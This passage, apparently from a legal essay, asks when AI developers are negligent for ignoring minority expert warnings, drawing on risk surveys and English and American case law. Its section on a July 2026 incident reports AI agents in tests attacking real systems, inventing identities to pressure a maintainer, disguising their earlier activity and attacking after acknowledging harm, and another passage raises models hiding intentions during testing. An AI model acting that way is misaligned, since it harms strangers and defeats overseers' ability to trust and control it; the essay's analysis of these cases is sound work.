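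The dispute returned in 2008 to the Appellate Body, which ruled that a panel should not have taken advice from two scientists who had been directly involved in the international safety evaluations the Europeans were challenging. By the same reasoning, a court that wants neutral advice on whether a developer's tests were adequate should not get it from the people who designed those tests.

The hormones ruling permits caution but does not require it, so the United States and Canada could lawfully go on allowing the hormones on the same evidence. The ruling also concerns governments under trade law, and does not bind an English or American court deciding a negligence claim against a company. It resembles *Bolam* in the case where the developer delays its release and a disappointed hospital sues, because in both the views of a respected minority protect someone who has chosen to be careful.

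### What AI experts believe

Surveys are the best evidence of how many AI experts are worried, but their respondents and questions differ. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to name their main worry. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the latest predictions from a panel that the institute consults repeatedly.

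| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading AI venues | 15% | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, in three wordings | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the wording; 41% to 51% gave 10% or more |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 7.6% | The one thing that most worries them about AI | About 3% named existential risk |
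| Saeri and colleagues, September–November 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries | 20% of the invitations that the team could track | Chance within five years of over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society, for 24 separate risks | Average of 10% or more for 18 of the risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts on its panel | Standing panel | Chance by 2100 that AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

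The 2023 survey is the most quoted, but its respondents answered before anyone had seen today's models. Their answers also depended on the wording of the questions. The median estimate was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances", but 10% for the same outcome from humans' inability to control advanced AI. The second event is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely. No individual contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions. When Grace and colleagues asked about the long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

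O'Donovan and colleagues think surveys like this one are badly framed, because they treat researchers as having privileged insight into the future and hide how uncertain those researchers are. In their own survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits equal or outweigh its risks. Far more named malicious use or misinformation as their main worry than named extinction. But a researcher's main worry shows their priorities, not how likely they think extinction is. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 10% may still worry more about fake videos, because those already exist.

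The specialists in the survey by Saeri and colleagues gave much higher figures over a much shorter period, including an average of 21% for a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks within five years. But their threshold was lower, since a loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic even if nobody died. They gave the 21% figure when asked to assume that companies and governments took no new precautions against AI's risks. When they assumed practical, cost-effective precautions, the average fell to 12%. That drop of nearly half would interest a court more than either figure, because a negligence claim is about what precautions would have achieved.

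The 2026 panel had a far more demanding threshold. A median of 10% means that at least half of the experts who answered gave 10% or more, assuming that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Opinions differ on how likely that is. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert in late 2025 expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that this "rapid" scenario best matched what had happened. The institute first reported the figure as a probability, then issued a correction after a reader pointed out that the experts had not been asked for a probability.

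The International AI Safety Report 2026, by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes wide expert disagreement about the likelihood of losing control of AI systems and gives no single estimate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects individual estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe, which range from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for the same line of research, puts the chance at 20%.

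### Warnings from inside the companies

Some of the most worried people build the models. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, all from frontier developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A few days later there were 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Willison (2026).

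The letter's request is more limited than its number of signatories might suggest. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes its statement that at some future point "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". Someone could sign the letter without thinking that a slowdown is necessary now, or that any particular model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company.

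The companies' leaders have gone further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". It also quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score better on an evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the company paused training because of the incident, and that Altman later said AI development might have to slow down so that society could prepare.

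These statements would help the bereaved families answer a developer that called the danger a fringe idea, but they would not prove breach. Amodei's figure covers everything that might go wrong with AI from any company, and nobody can turn it into a probability for one release. He also keeps releasing models. He may agree with the dissenters about the size of the danger but disagree about what a responsible company should do, perhaps because he thinks less careful companies would otherwise lead the field.

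### Who is in the minority

Only some of the critics' claims are minority views. Most AI researchers accept that a catastrophe is a real possibility, so a developer that ignored it altogether would be in the minority. In 2023, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, and 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Two-thirds of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects.

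Researchers are almost evenly divided on whether the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%, although their answers depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe and the assumed pace of progress. They were also divided when Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future: 35% preferred a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. Those who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits are a minority, at 9% in the 2024 survey.

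None of these surveys asked whether a company should release a particular model without a particular test. The families would have to prove a claim about that specific decision, and experts might divide on it quite differently. An expert who puts the long-run risk of extinction at 20% may see no danger in the next model, and one who thinks the idea of extinction is absurd may still be appalled that a company skipped a test for cyberattacks. A court would therefore need to identify the exact claim before counting the experts who support it.

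### The sceptics' case, and the replies

The sceptics have a strong argument that selection skews expert opinion on AI risk. People who believe that AI may kill everyone are more likely than others to study the danger for a living, and may be more likely to answer questions about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. People who came to an event on the subject at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50%, while AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a very similar question. Selection also affects professional experts. At a forecasting tournament in 2022, 42% of the experts and 9% of the generalist forecasters had attended meetings of effective altruists, a movement that regards AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

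Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also questions who chose to reply to the 2023 survey. The researchers had kept their invitations vague about the subject, offered $50 for a reply, and looked for signs of bias without finding any large enough to change the results much. AI Impacts, the group behind that survey, says in its *FAQ* that the response rate for O'Donovan's survey was 4%, not 7.6%. Both figures are right, because about 7.6% of the people invited began O'Donovan's survey, but the 4,260 responses in the analysis are only about 4% of the invitations.

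The selection argument is a good reason to distrust the survey's percentages, but not to conclude that hardly any AI researchers are worried. About 1,000 respondents, or 38%, gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation would have given a lower figure, those 1,000 would still be more than 5% of the 18,459 whom the invitation reached. That is a small minority, but proportionally about five times as large as the eleven surgeons among their thousand colleagues.

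Sceptics also question the experts' forecasting ability. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament that compared experts with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting short-range events. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Grace and colleagues accept that expertise in AI does not make someone good at predicting the future. Their respondents expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2047, but not to be able to do every job until 2116.

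Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and that record doesn't show skill at judging something that has never happened. They also don't dismiss AI's dangers. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts. AI researchers' combined forecast of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. Expecting faster progress is not the same as expecting more danger, but the change weakens the argument that the danger is far off.

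A court should also recognize that weak forecasting undermines both sides' estimates. If nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI disaster, the majority's figure of one in 10,000 is no better founded than the minority's one in 50. A developer that dismisses the minority's figure as a guess therefore cannot present the majority's as a measurement.

The sceptics have a stronger case when they complain that the questions are vague. Extinction, permanent disempowerment and a $100 billion loss are very different events, and surveys combine some of them in a single question. In the Scientific American article, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complains that such numbers are not backed by careful risk analysis. His complaint is fair, and it is the best reason not to accept a survey in place of an explanation of how the harm would happen. It applies less to an individual expert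 who has tested a model and can describe what went wrong.

The last objection concerns the motives of those who warn of catastrophe. Such warnings make a company's product sound powerful, may attract investors, and may encourage rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Safety organisations also raise money by describing dangers. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology while having a political or financial stake in it. That advice should apply to optimists too, since a developer earns money from releasing a model and bears only a small part of the harm if it kills strangers. Saeri and colleagues describe this as moral hazard, because a company that slows down loses business while the benefits of its caution go to society at large.

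Most individual dissenters have no obvious reason to invent a danger. An employee with shares in an AI company will usually lose money if the company has to delay its products, so that employee's warning deserves more weight than the same warning from a competitor. The case is less clear for the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", because a slowdown that applied to every company would cost their employers much less than one that applied only to their own. A judge should consider these interests when deciding how closely to examine an opinion, but an expert with a stake in the outcome can still be right, and nearly all of the developer's witnesses will have interests too.

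### The 30% under examination

Suppose the families look into the 30% who put the risk at one in 50. A few belong to a team that removed the safeguards from the developer's previous model and got it to help beginners plan an attack. Many more distrust advanced AI in general and have never studied this developer's models. Others work for a rival that would gain from a 90-day delay.

The team's evidence is by far the most useful to the families, though only five people did the work. The team studied a step that matters, and the developer could have repeated the experiment. The general critics show that the concern is widespread, but they cannot say what is wrong with the new model or why 90 days of tests would find it. The rival's employees may know more than anyone about how such models fail. A court should not ignore them, though it would want someone independent to confirm what they say.

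The 70% should face the same examination. If most of them had also never studied the developer's models and put the risk at one in 10,000 because AI disasters sound far-fetched, they would be no better informed than the general critics. The developer would then have to rely on the supporters who had read the team's experiment and could explain why the new model would behave differently.

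## When a minority's warning creates a duty to investigate

If the developer in the release example never read the five-person team's experiment, the *Bolam* cases would give the families little help, because the majority in *Adams* held that failing to consult anyone is not a breach in itself. English judges have been stricter with employers, manufacturers and designers, who must keep up with developing knowledge and may have to respond to a warning years before most experts accept it. These cases are the best legal support for letting a minority constrain a developer, although they mainly require that someone investigate the warning.

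### The employer's duty to keep up

*Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968) concerned a toolsetter who died of scrotal cancer after years of work that soaked his clothes in mineral oil. The factory's doctor knew the oil could cause this cancer but had neither warned the men nor arranged regular examinations. Mr Justice Swanwick held the company liable for the doctor's failure.

The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) quotes Swanwick's summary of the law, which both sides accepted. An employer may follow a recognised practice that has long worked without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it is clearly bad. Where knowledge is developing, the employer must keep "reasonably abreast of it" and not be too slow to apply it. An employer that knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than average precautions. An employer must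 weigh the likelihood and seriousness of an injury against the cost, inconvenience and probable effectiveness of the precautions.

Mr Justice Mustill developed the test in *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), a case about deafness among shipyard workers. He said that an industry may regard some risks as inescapable for decades, until attitudes or technology change, and that employers are not liable for those risks in the meantime. An employer can be negligent for failing to seek out facts that are not obvious, but Mustill said a court should be "slow to blame him for not ploughing a lone furrow".

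Swanwick's test does not require a majority of experts to agree before an employer must act. But it does refer to knowledge, and an expert's warning may add very little to it. The five-person team's experiment produced knowledge, while an unsupported estimate that the risk is one in 50 is at most a reason to investigate.

### Noise in the knitting factories

*Baker* was a test of these principles in the knitting industry of Derbyshire and Nottingham. Mrs Baker started work at a factory in 1971 and spent 18 years in noise of about 85 decibels, which slightly damaged her hearing. The trial judge valued the injury at £5,000 but dismissed her claim.

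The dispute in *Baker* was about when a reasonable employer should have acted on a known risk. By the early 1970s, employers could have known that noise below 90 decibels might harm some susceptible workers. A government Code of Practice published in 1972 set 90 decibels as the limit for an eight-hour day, but included a note that this limit was not guaranteed to remove all risk. Tables published by 1976 allowed an employer with some mathematical help to estimate how many workers would be harmed. In 1982 the European Commission proposed a limit of 85 decibels, but withdrew the proposal two years later after industry objected. A milder directive followed in 1986, and British regulations took effect at the start of 1990.

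The Supreme Court held, by three judges to two, that an average employer could rely on the Code until the late 1980s. Mrs Baker lost because her employer was an average one. An engineer had testified that he and his colleagues advised employers on how to comply with the Code, not on how to avoid foreseeable harm to their workers. None of the employers had asked who in their factories was at risk or how big the risk was. The trial judge held that they were not in breach for failing to ask, and the majority let his conclusion stand.

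That ruling is the most serious obstacle to any general duty to investigate. But it depended on an official limit that an expert committee had worked out and the government had published. Lord Dyson added that following a code will not always be a defence, because interested parties may have lobbied to weaken it, everyone in the field may have become apathetic about the danger, or the code may have fallen behind the science. AI developers have no official figure like 90 decibels for the risk of catastrophe. Their own safety policies are a poor substitute, since the companies wrote the rules they have to follow.

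### Employers who knew better

The judges in *Baker* disagreed about two larger employers, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly. In the first half of 1983, Courtaulds' legal department and medical officer strongly recommended hearing protectors for anyone exposed to between 85 and 90 decibels. Pretty Polly had explained in a December 1982 memorandum that eliminating the risk of hearing damage would require a limit of 80 decibels. Courtaulds had also opposed the European proposal because of cost and competition, not because it thought the noise was harmless. The trial judge held that both companies should have protected their workers from the start of 1985, five years before the average employer had to.

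Lord Mance thought this was wrong. He accepted that a company should act on new facts from its research, but these companies had only taken a more cautious view of public information. Holding them liable would, in his view, blame them for being more cautious than others but not cautious enough. Lord Dyson disagreed. He thought the companies' conclusion that the official limit was no longer acceptable was enough to make them liable. Lord Mance's view did not attract a majority, so the trial judge's decision about the two companies stood.

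In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Smith had said, in language close to *Bolam*, that employers were safe from liability while a responsible body of opinion regarded the noise as acceptable. In her view, Courtaulds could no longer have thought by early 1983 that such a body existed. If a court applied that reasoning to AI, a developer that stopped believing the 70% could lose the protection of their opinion, and its internal emails might matter more than any survey because they could show what it believed.

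The disagreement between Lord Mance and Lord Dyson would matter in a case about AI. Under Lord Mance's approach, Dario Amodei's high risk estimate is only a more pessimistic view of evidence that everyone shares, and would not oblige Anthropic to do more than its rivals. Under Lord Dyson's approach, the estimate might oblige Anthropic to do more if it had also concluded that a particular release needed more precautions. But if a company's own tests show that its new model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, both judges would count that as greater knowledge.

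Lord Kerr dissented on the main question. He held that employers who relied on the Code also had to accept the warning in it. The Code's foreword called it "a blueprint for action", so he thought it could not justify inaction. In his view, the warning should have led employers to watch for later publications, and from 1976 they could have estimated the harm. The families could adapt this argument. A developer that relies on a survey to show that 70% of specialists support it also proves that it knew of the other 30%'s warning. The majority's answer to Lord Kerr was that employers could trust an official limit, but the developer has no such limit.

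### An old hazard and an early warning

In *Vacwell Engineering v BDH Chemicals* (1969), the High Court held that BDH should have searched the scientific literature more thoroughly for a chemical's dangers, even though nobody had warned it directly. BDH had supplied an engineering company with boron tribromide, which reacts violently with water, in glass ampoules whose labels warned only of a harmful vapour. In 1966 a physicist was washing the labels off some ampoules in a sink when an explosion killed him. BDH's chemists had checked several modern reference books, which did not mention the danger, but nineteenth-century chemists had reported it.

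*Vacwell* shows that a manufacturer can be expected to know about a hazard even if almost everyone in the field has forgotten it. The case was easier than one about AI would be, since the older chemists had described a reaction that anyone could confirm with a little water. An AI developer would be in much the same position as BDH if it missed a published method for removing safeguards, but not if it missed an essay predicting disaster.

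The human growth hormone litigation, decided by the High Court in 1996, is closer to the problem of a dissenting minority. From 1959, British doctors treated nearly 2,000 unusually short children with growth hormone taken from the pituitary glands of corpses. In October 1976 Alan Dickinson, who studied the sheep disease scrapie, warned the Medical Research Council that the hormone might transmit Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a related and invariably fatal human brain disease. At the time, no patient was known to have developed CJD. The programme continued until 1985, when the first deaths among patients came to light.

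Mr Justice Morland held that the authorities should have stopped giving the hormone to new patients from July 1977. This duty did not depend on a death, or on most specialists agreeing with Dickinson. Dickinson had relevant expertise and described a plausible way for the disease to spread, and the consequences would be fatal if he was right. Morland allowed the authorities some months to consider the warning before they had to act.

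This is probably the English case that best supports the dissenters, because a single scientist's warning led to a finding of negligence against people who carried on despite it. But the authorities already owed the children a duty of care, whereas a developer's duty to strangers is unsettled in England. Dickinson's warning also concerned one product and one disease. The authorities could have done little about a general warning that modern medicine was becoming reckless.

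### Designs that nobody has tried

A frontier developer often has no established practice to follow, because nobody has built a model like its new one. The House of Lords considered a similar problem in *Independent Broadcasting Authority v EMI Electronics and BICC Construction* (1980). BICC had designed a cylindrical television mast about 1,250 feet high at Emley Moor in Yorkshire. During construction, the broadcasting authority asked whether the wind might make such masts oscillate, and BICC replied that it was satisfied they would not oscillate dangerously. The mast collapsed in March 1969, when uneven ice on its supporting cables combined with oscillations caused by the wind.

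BICC had not properly considered what ice and wind could do together. It argued that it had been working at the limits of engineering knowledge. The Lords accepted this but still held it negligent. Lord Edmund-Davies said that the law expects even pioneers to be prudent. He reasoned that a designer who lacks experience and reliable expert advice has all the more reason to identify the problems and think them through. If the danger to people is substantial and the designer cannot be reasonably certain of removing it, he said, the only proper course may be to abandon the project.

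His remarks are the closest English authority for the demand that a developer not release a model at all. They were not necessary to the decision, since BICC could have designed a stronger mast. They also concern a danger that is manifest as well as substantial, and the experts dispute whether the danger from a new AI model is manifest. The ruling on BICC's failure to think the problem through is more useful to the families, because it means that a developer cannot excuse an unexamined danger by saying that its model was the first of its kind.

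### The American manufacturer as expert

American law has a similar rule for manufacturers. Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation in Texas from 1936 to 1969 and developed asbestosis and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court applying Texas law upheld a verdict against the insulation's makers for failing to warn him.

The court held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert in their own products. They had to keep up with scientific discoveries and test their products as thoroughly as the danger warranted. The manufacturers argued that scientists had not established the danger to insulation workers until a large study in the 1960s. But researchers had known for decades that asbestos dust caused lung disease, and none of the manufacturers had tested how their products affected the people who installed them.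 A jury could find that they should have discovered the risk for themselves.

Borel won under strict liability, but the manufacturers had to warn only of dangers they could reasonably have foreseen, so the court's account of what they should have known resembles negligence law. That account also helps answer a developer that calls a risk unproven. If only the developer has full access to the model, outsiders may be unable to prove anything until it tests the model or lets them test it. But *Borel* is mainly about warning users. A duty to warn the public about a catastrophic risk raises different questions, which belong under disclosure.

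### The limit against hindsight

Someone who predicted a disaster is often easy to find afterwards, and *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) limits how far courts can rely on such a prediction. In October 1947 two men at a hospital in Chesterfield received spinal anaesthetics for minor operations, and both were permanently paralysed. The hospital kept its glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too small to see. Doctors did not generally know of this danger until a textbook described it in 1951.

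The Court of Appeal held that the anaesthetist had not been negligent. Lord Justice Denning said the judges "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". A hospital that used the same method after 1951 would have been negligent, but in 1947 no reasonable search would have found the danger. In *Baker*, Lord Saville similarly thought the dissenting judges relied to a significant degree on hindsight.

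The date and specificity of a warning therefore both matter. If someone carried out an attack with an engineered virus, a warning from the previous year that a particular model could help people make that virus would be strong evidence of what the developer should have known. A general prediction that AI would end in catastrophe would be much weaker evidence, because thousands of such predictions exist and a court could match one to almost any disaster.

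### Search, test, answer, act

These cases support a graded duty, in which each step depends on the findings of the previous one. No court has yet combined the cases into a single rule for expert warnings.

A company that receives a credible warning should first search for what is already known, including in its own records. *Vacwell* and *Borel* both support this, and a search takes so little effort that even a small minority's warning can justify it. If the search turns up a specific way the harm could happen, the company should test whether its own product can cause it. Its effort should grow with the danger, as *Borel* requires, and with the novelty of the design, as *IBA* suggests.

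The company should then have someone with the authority to delay the project review the argument and the test results, and give reasons for accepting or rejecting them. This would partly make up for a weakness in *Bolitho*, which lets a company win on reasoning that its experts produce only at trial. Under a graded duty, a court would also ask whether anyone gave those reasons before the release. Of the four steps, this one has the least support in English authority, and *Adams* weighs against it if *Bolam* applies to developers.

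If the company cannot answer the warning, it should act, but it need not choose the most drastic response. In the hormone case, the first proper response was to start no new patients on the treatment. A developer could release a model only to a few trusted users, remove a dangerous ability or run the longer tests. Lord Edmund-Davies's remarks about abandoning a project would apply only if no such measure would work and the danger remained grave.

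This duty lets the minority make a developer find out whether their warning is right, but it doesn't give them a veto. A developer that has searched, tested and given a defensible answer may go ahead even if 30% of the field still disagrees.

### Whether inquiry would ever end

One objection to this duty is that critics can produce warnings faster than a developer can investigate them. Lord Mance raised a similar concern in *Baker*. He reasoned that if employers had to address risks that responsible employers did not yet think called for action, anyone aware of more than a trivial risk would have to deal with it unless the cost was prohibitive. A developer might spend all its money on inquiries without making anyone safer, and might miss a serious warning among hundreds of weak ones.

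To keep the duty within bounds, a company can answer repeated versions of the same argument once, and reopen the question only when someone produces new evidence. If a warning describes no mechanism, the company can reject it without testing, because there is nothing to test. It can also stop investigating when further work is unlikely to change its decision. In a 2004 case about vibration injuries, Lady Justice Hale distinguished between holding that an employer should have known of a risk and holding that it should have taken certain steps. A court can therefore require a company to learn about a danger without deciding in advance that it must do anything more.

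These limits work well for claims about what a model can do, but less well for the fear that a future system will hide its intentions during testing. No test can fully answer that warning, because the tests themselves may mislead. A developer that had to keep testing until the dissenters were satisfied might never release anything. A sensible rule would require the developer to explain what its tests can and cannot detect and what else it relies on, such as monitoring after release. Some dissenters will think that explanation far from adequate, and they may be right, but a negligence court could not resolve the disagreement by ordering more research.

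The trial judge in *Baker* admitted that his approach left employers with safety departments worse off than employers who were ignorant. One of the smaller employers apparently knew nothing about the Code and still escaped liability. A rule like the one in *Vacwell*, which penalises ignorance that an easy search would have cured, reduces the incentive not to look.

### What the companies' own policies require

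OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop or release without stronger safeguards. The companies revise these frameworks often, so a court would need the version in force when the company made its decision.

AI developers' provisions for internal dissent mostly concern compliance. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets up an internal Safety Advisory Group to review the evidence and make recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the decision. Employees can raise concerns about breaches of the framework or how the company applies it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has allowed staff to report suspected breaches anonymously to a designated officer. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework focuses on a written safety case, which the company's governance bodies review, rather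 than on how employees can object.

A channel for reporting breaches is useful, but it doesn't help an employee who thinks the company has followed its policy perfectly and is still about to release something dangerous. The graded duty would entitle that employee to a reasoned answer from someone who can stop the release. The difficulty in the hormone case didn't come from a broken rule either.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use some outside review but keep considerable control over it. OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for outside testing when the company thinks a release warrants it and the testing is feasible. Anthropic's February 2026 framework provides for outside expert review of its risk reports in some circumstances. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework allows for consulting outsiders. A reviewer chosen by the developer can still do good work, but a court would want to know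 whether the reviewer could see the evidence that worried the dissenters.

The frameworks also differ in how they account for rivals. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2026 version separates the precautions the company will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Google DeepMind warns in its framework that its precautions may protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

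The developer whose memorandum said only that two rivals would skip the tests would not meet OpenAI's conditions, because it never assessed the effect on overall risk. The conditions do not bind other companies, but the families could use them as evidence that a leading developer considered such an assessment necessary and feasible.

### The July 2026 incident

AI safety researchers had predicted for years that an AI agent might deceive people to achieve a difficult goal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw this happen in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes such deception as "largely theoretical" until recently.

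Anthropic had already raised a more general concern in April 2026. It said that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, was its best-aligned to date but also likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. (Alignment is how reliably a model acts as its developers intend, including respecting the limits they set.) Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using the model more widely inside the company. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to test long tasks on a network in so short a time.

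In late July, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times, using seven models. Agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left them connected to the internet and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, as was common in such tests. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

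Claude Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities to press the maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no evidence of resulting harm. The institute admitted it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough. It had been, in the language of *Stokes*, too slow to apply developing knowledge.

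Anthropic was finding similar failures in its own records. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in one case, a model told to attack a fictional company instead compromised the website of a real company with the same name. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a fourth case from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

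The January case shows that a company's own files can contain a warning nobody has read. A court might expect a developer to search its test logs, just as BDH should have looked in old chemistry books. But Anthropic could reasonably reply that no one can read hundreds of millions of transcripts without a reason to suspect something. It had such a reason from July, and it then searched the transcripts.

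On 31 August, Anthropic acknowledged both its own incidents and AISI's in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In October it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. After that, Anthropic could no longer describe the failure as a critic's speculation. It had more than a cautious opinion and what Swanwick called greater than average knowledge, so even Lord Mance's narrower approach would probably require it to act.

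Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later replayed the incident in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As they added evidence, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking at the same rate. Even when the summary included a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 trials. Several other models, including some from OpenAI, also often attacked after acknowledging the harm.

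These findings also affect what rival developers ought to know. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's model before its public release. The test found such attacks more often than in two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI might answer that the safeguards were off and that the model may have realised no real people were involved. Järviniemi and colleagues found so much awareness of simulation in GPT-6 Astra that they left it out of one set of experiments. But they also advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model suspects a simulation, because Mythos 5 had called its real targets simulated. This argument is specific enough for a developer to test and answer, so the developer should do both under the graded duty.

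The July incident shows that particular models, without their usual safeguards, will sometimes deceive and attack strangers to finish a task. It does not prove that the dissenters are right about catastrophe. If a developer later gave such a model open internet access without monitoring and it caused this kind of harm, *Roe* would be very little use as a defence. But the incident would be largely irrelevant if the harm came from an engineered virus, and the families would need to rely on a warning about that danger.

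### The team's warning in the release example

Suppose the five researchers send the developer their experiment a month before the release. The developer spends a day reading it and two weeks repeating it on the new model, finds that the model gives beginners no useful help, and writes down why. The developer has probably done enough about this warning, even if the researchers are unconvinced and it skips the 90 days of broader tests.

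If the experiment succeeds on the new model, the developer has evidence that most of the 70% lack. They made their estimate of one in 10,000 without this result, so the developer can no longer rely on that estimate as much. The developer might fix the fault, restrict the release or run the longer tests. It would need a very good reason to do none of these. Its rivals' plans would not be a good enough reason unless the developer could show that the rivals' models already gave attackers the same help.

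If the developer deletes the email unread, the families can argue that it failed to take an easy and obvious step. The developer would cite *Baker*, where employers who never asked about the risk were not in breach. The families would reply that those employers had an official limit to rely on. The families have the better argument, at least if the court treats the developer like an employer or manufacturer rather than like the council in *Adams*. They would still have to prove that two weeks of work would have exposed the fault that killed 10,000 people.

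## Weighing a disputed chance of very great harm

A developer that has investigated a warning may still not know whether it is right, and must then decide how much to spend on a danger whose size experts dispute. English and American courts applying reasonable care would judge that decision by weighing how likely the harm was, how bad it would have been, and how much it would have cost to prevent. An American judge also wrote this comparison as a formula, which we can use to see how the disagreement in the release example affects the result.

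### A cricket ball, an eye and an oil spill

In August 1947 a batsman in Manchester hit a cricket ball nearly 100 yards, over a fence and into the road, where it injured Bessie Stone outside her house. When her case reached the House of Lords in *Bolton v Stone* (1951), Lord Porter noted that players had hit about six balls into the road in 38 years. Stone lost, because most of the judges thought an injury too unlikely for a reasonable club to guard against.

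Lord Reid agreed that the club was not negligent, but for a different reason. He would consider how likely a ball was to hit someone and how badly it might hurt them, but not how hard that was to prevent. In his view, a club that could not play without creating a substantial risk should not play there at all. AI's critics would like that rule because a developer that created a substantial risk could not defend itself by citing the cost of testing, or even of cancelling the release.

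In *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, Gilles (2002) searched the later English cases and found none in which a judge relied on Lord Reid's judgments to disregard the cost of precautions. The legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib reads those judgments as the true English rule, under which cost matters only when the risk is very small. Gilles replies that if that were the rule, claimants would simply argue that the risk was substantial. In practice, they name a precaution and try to show that it was easy to take. Lord Reid himself weighed costs in several later cases, including the one about the seaman who fell into an open hold.

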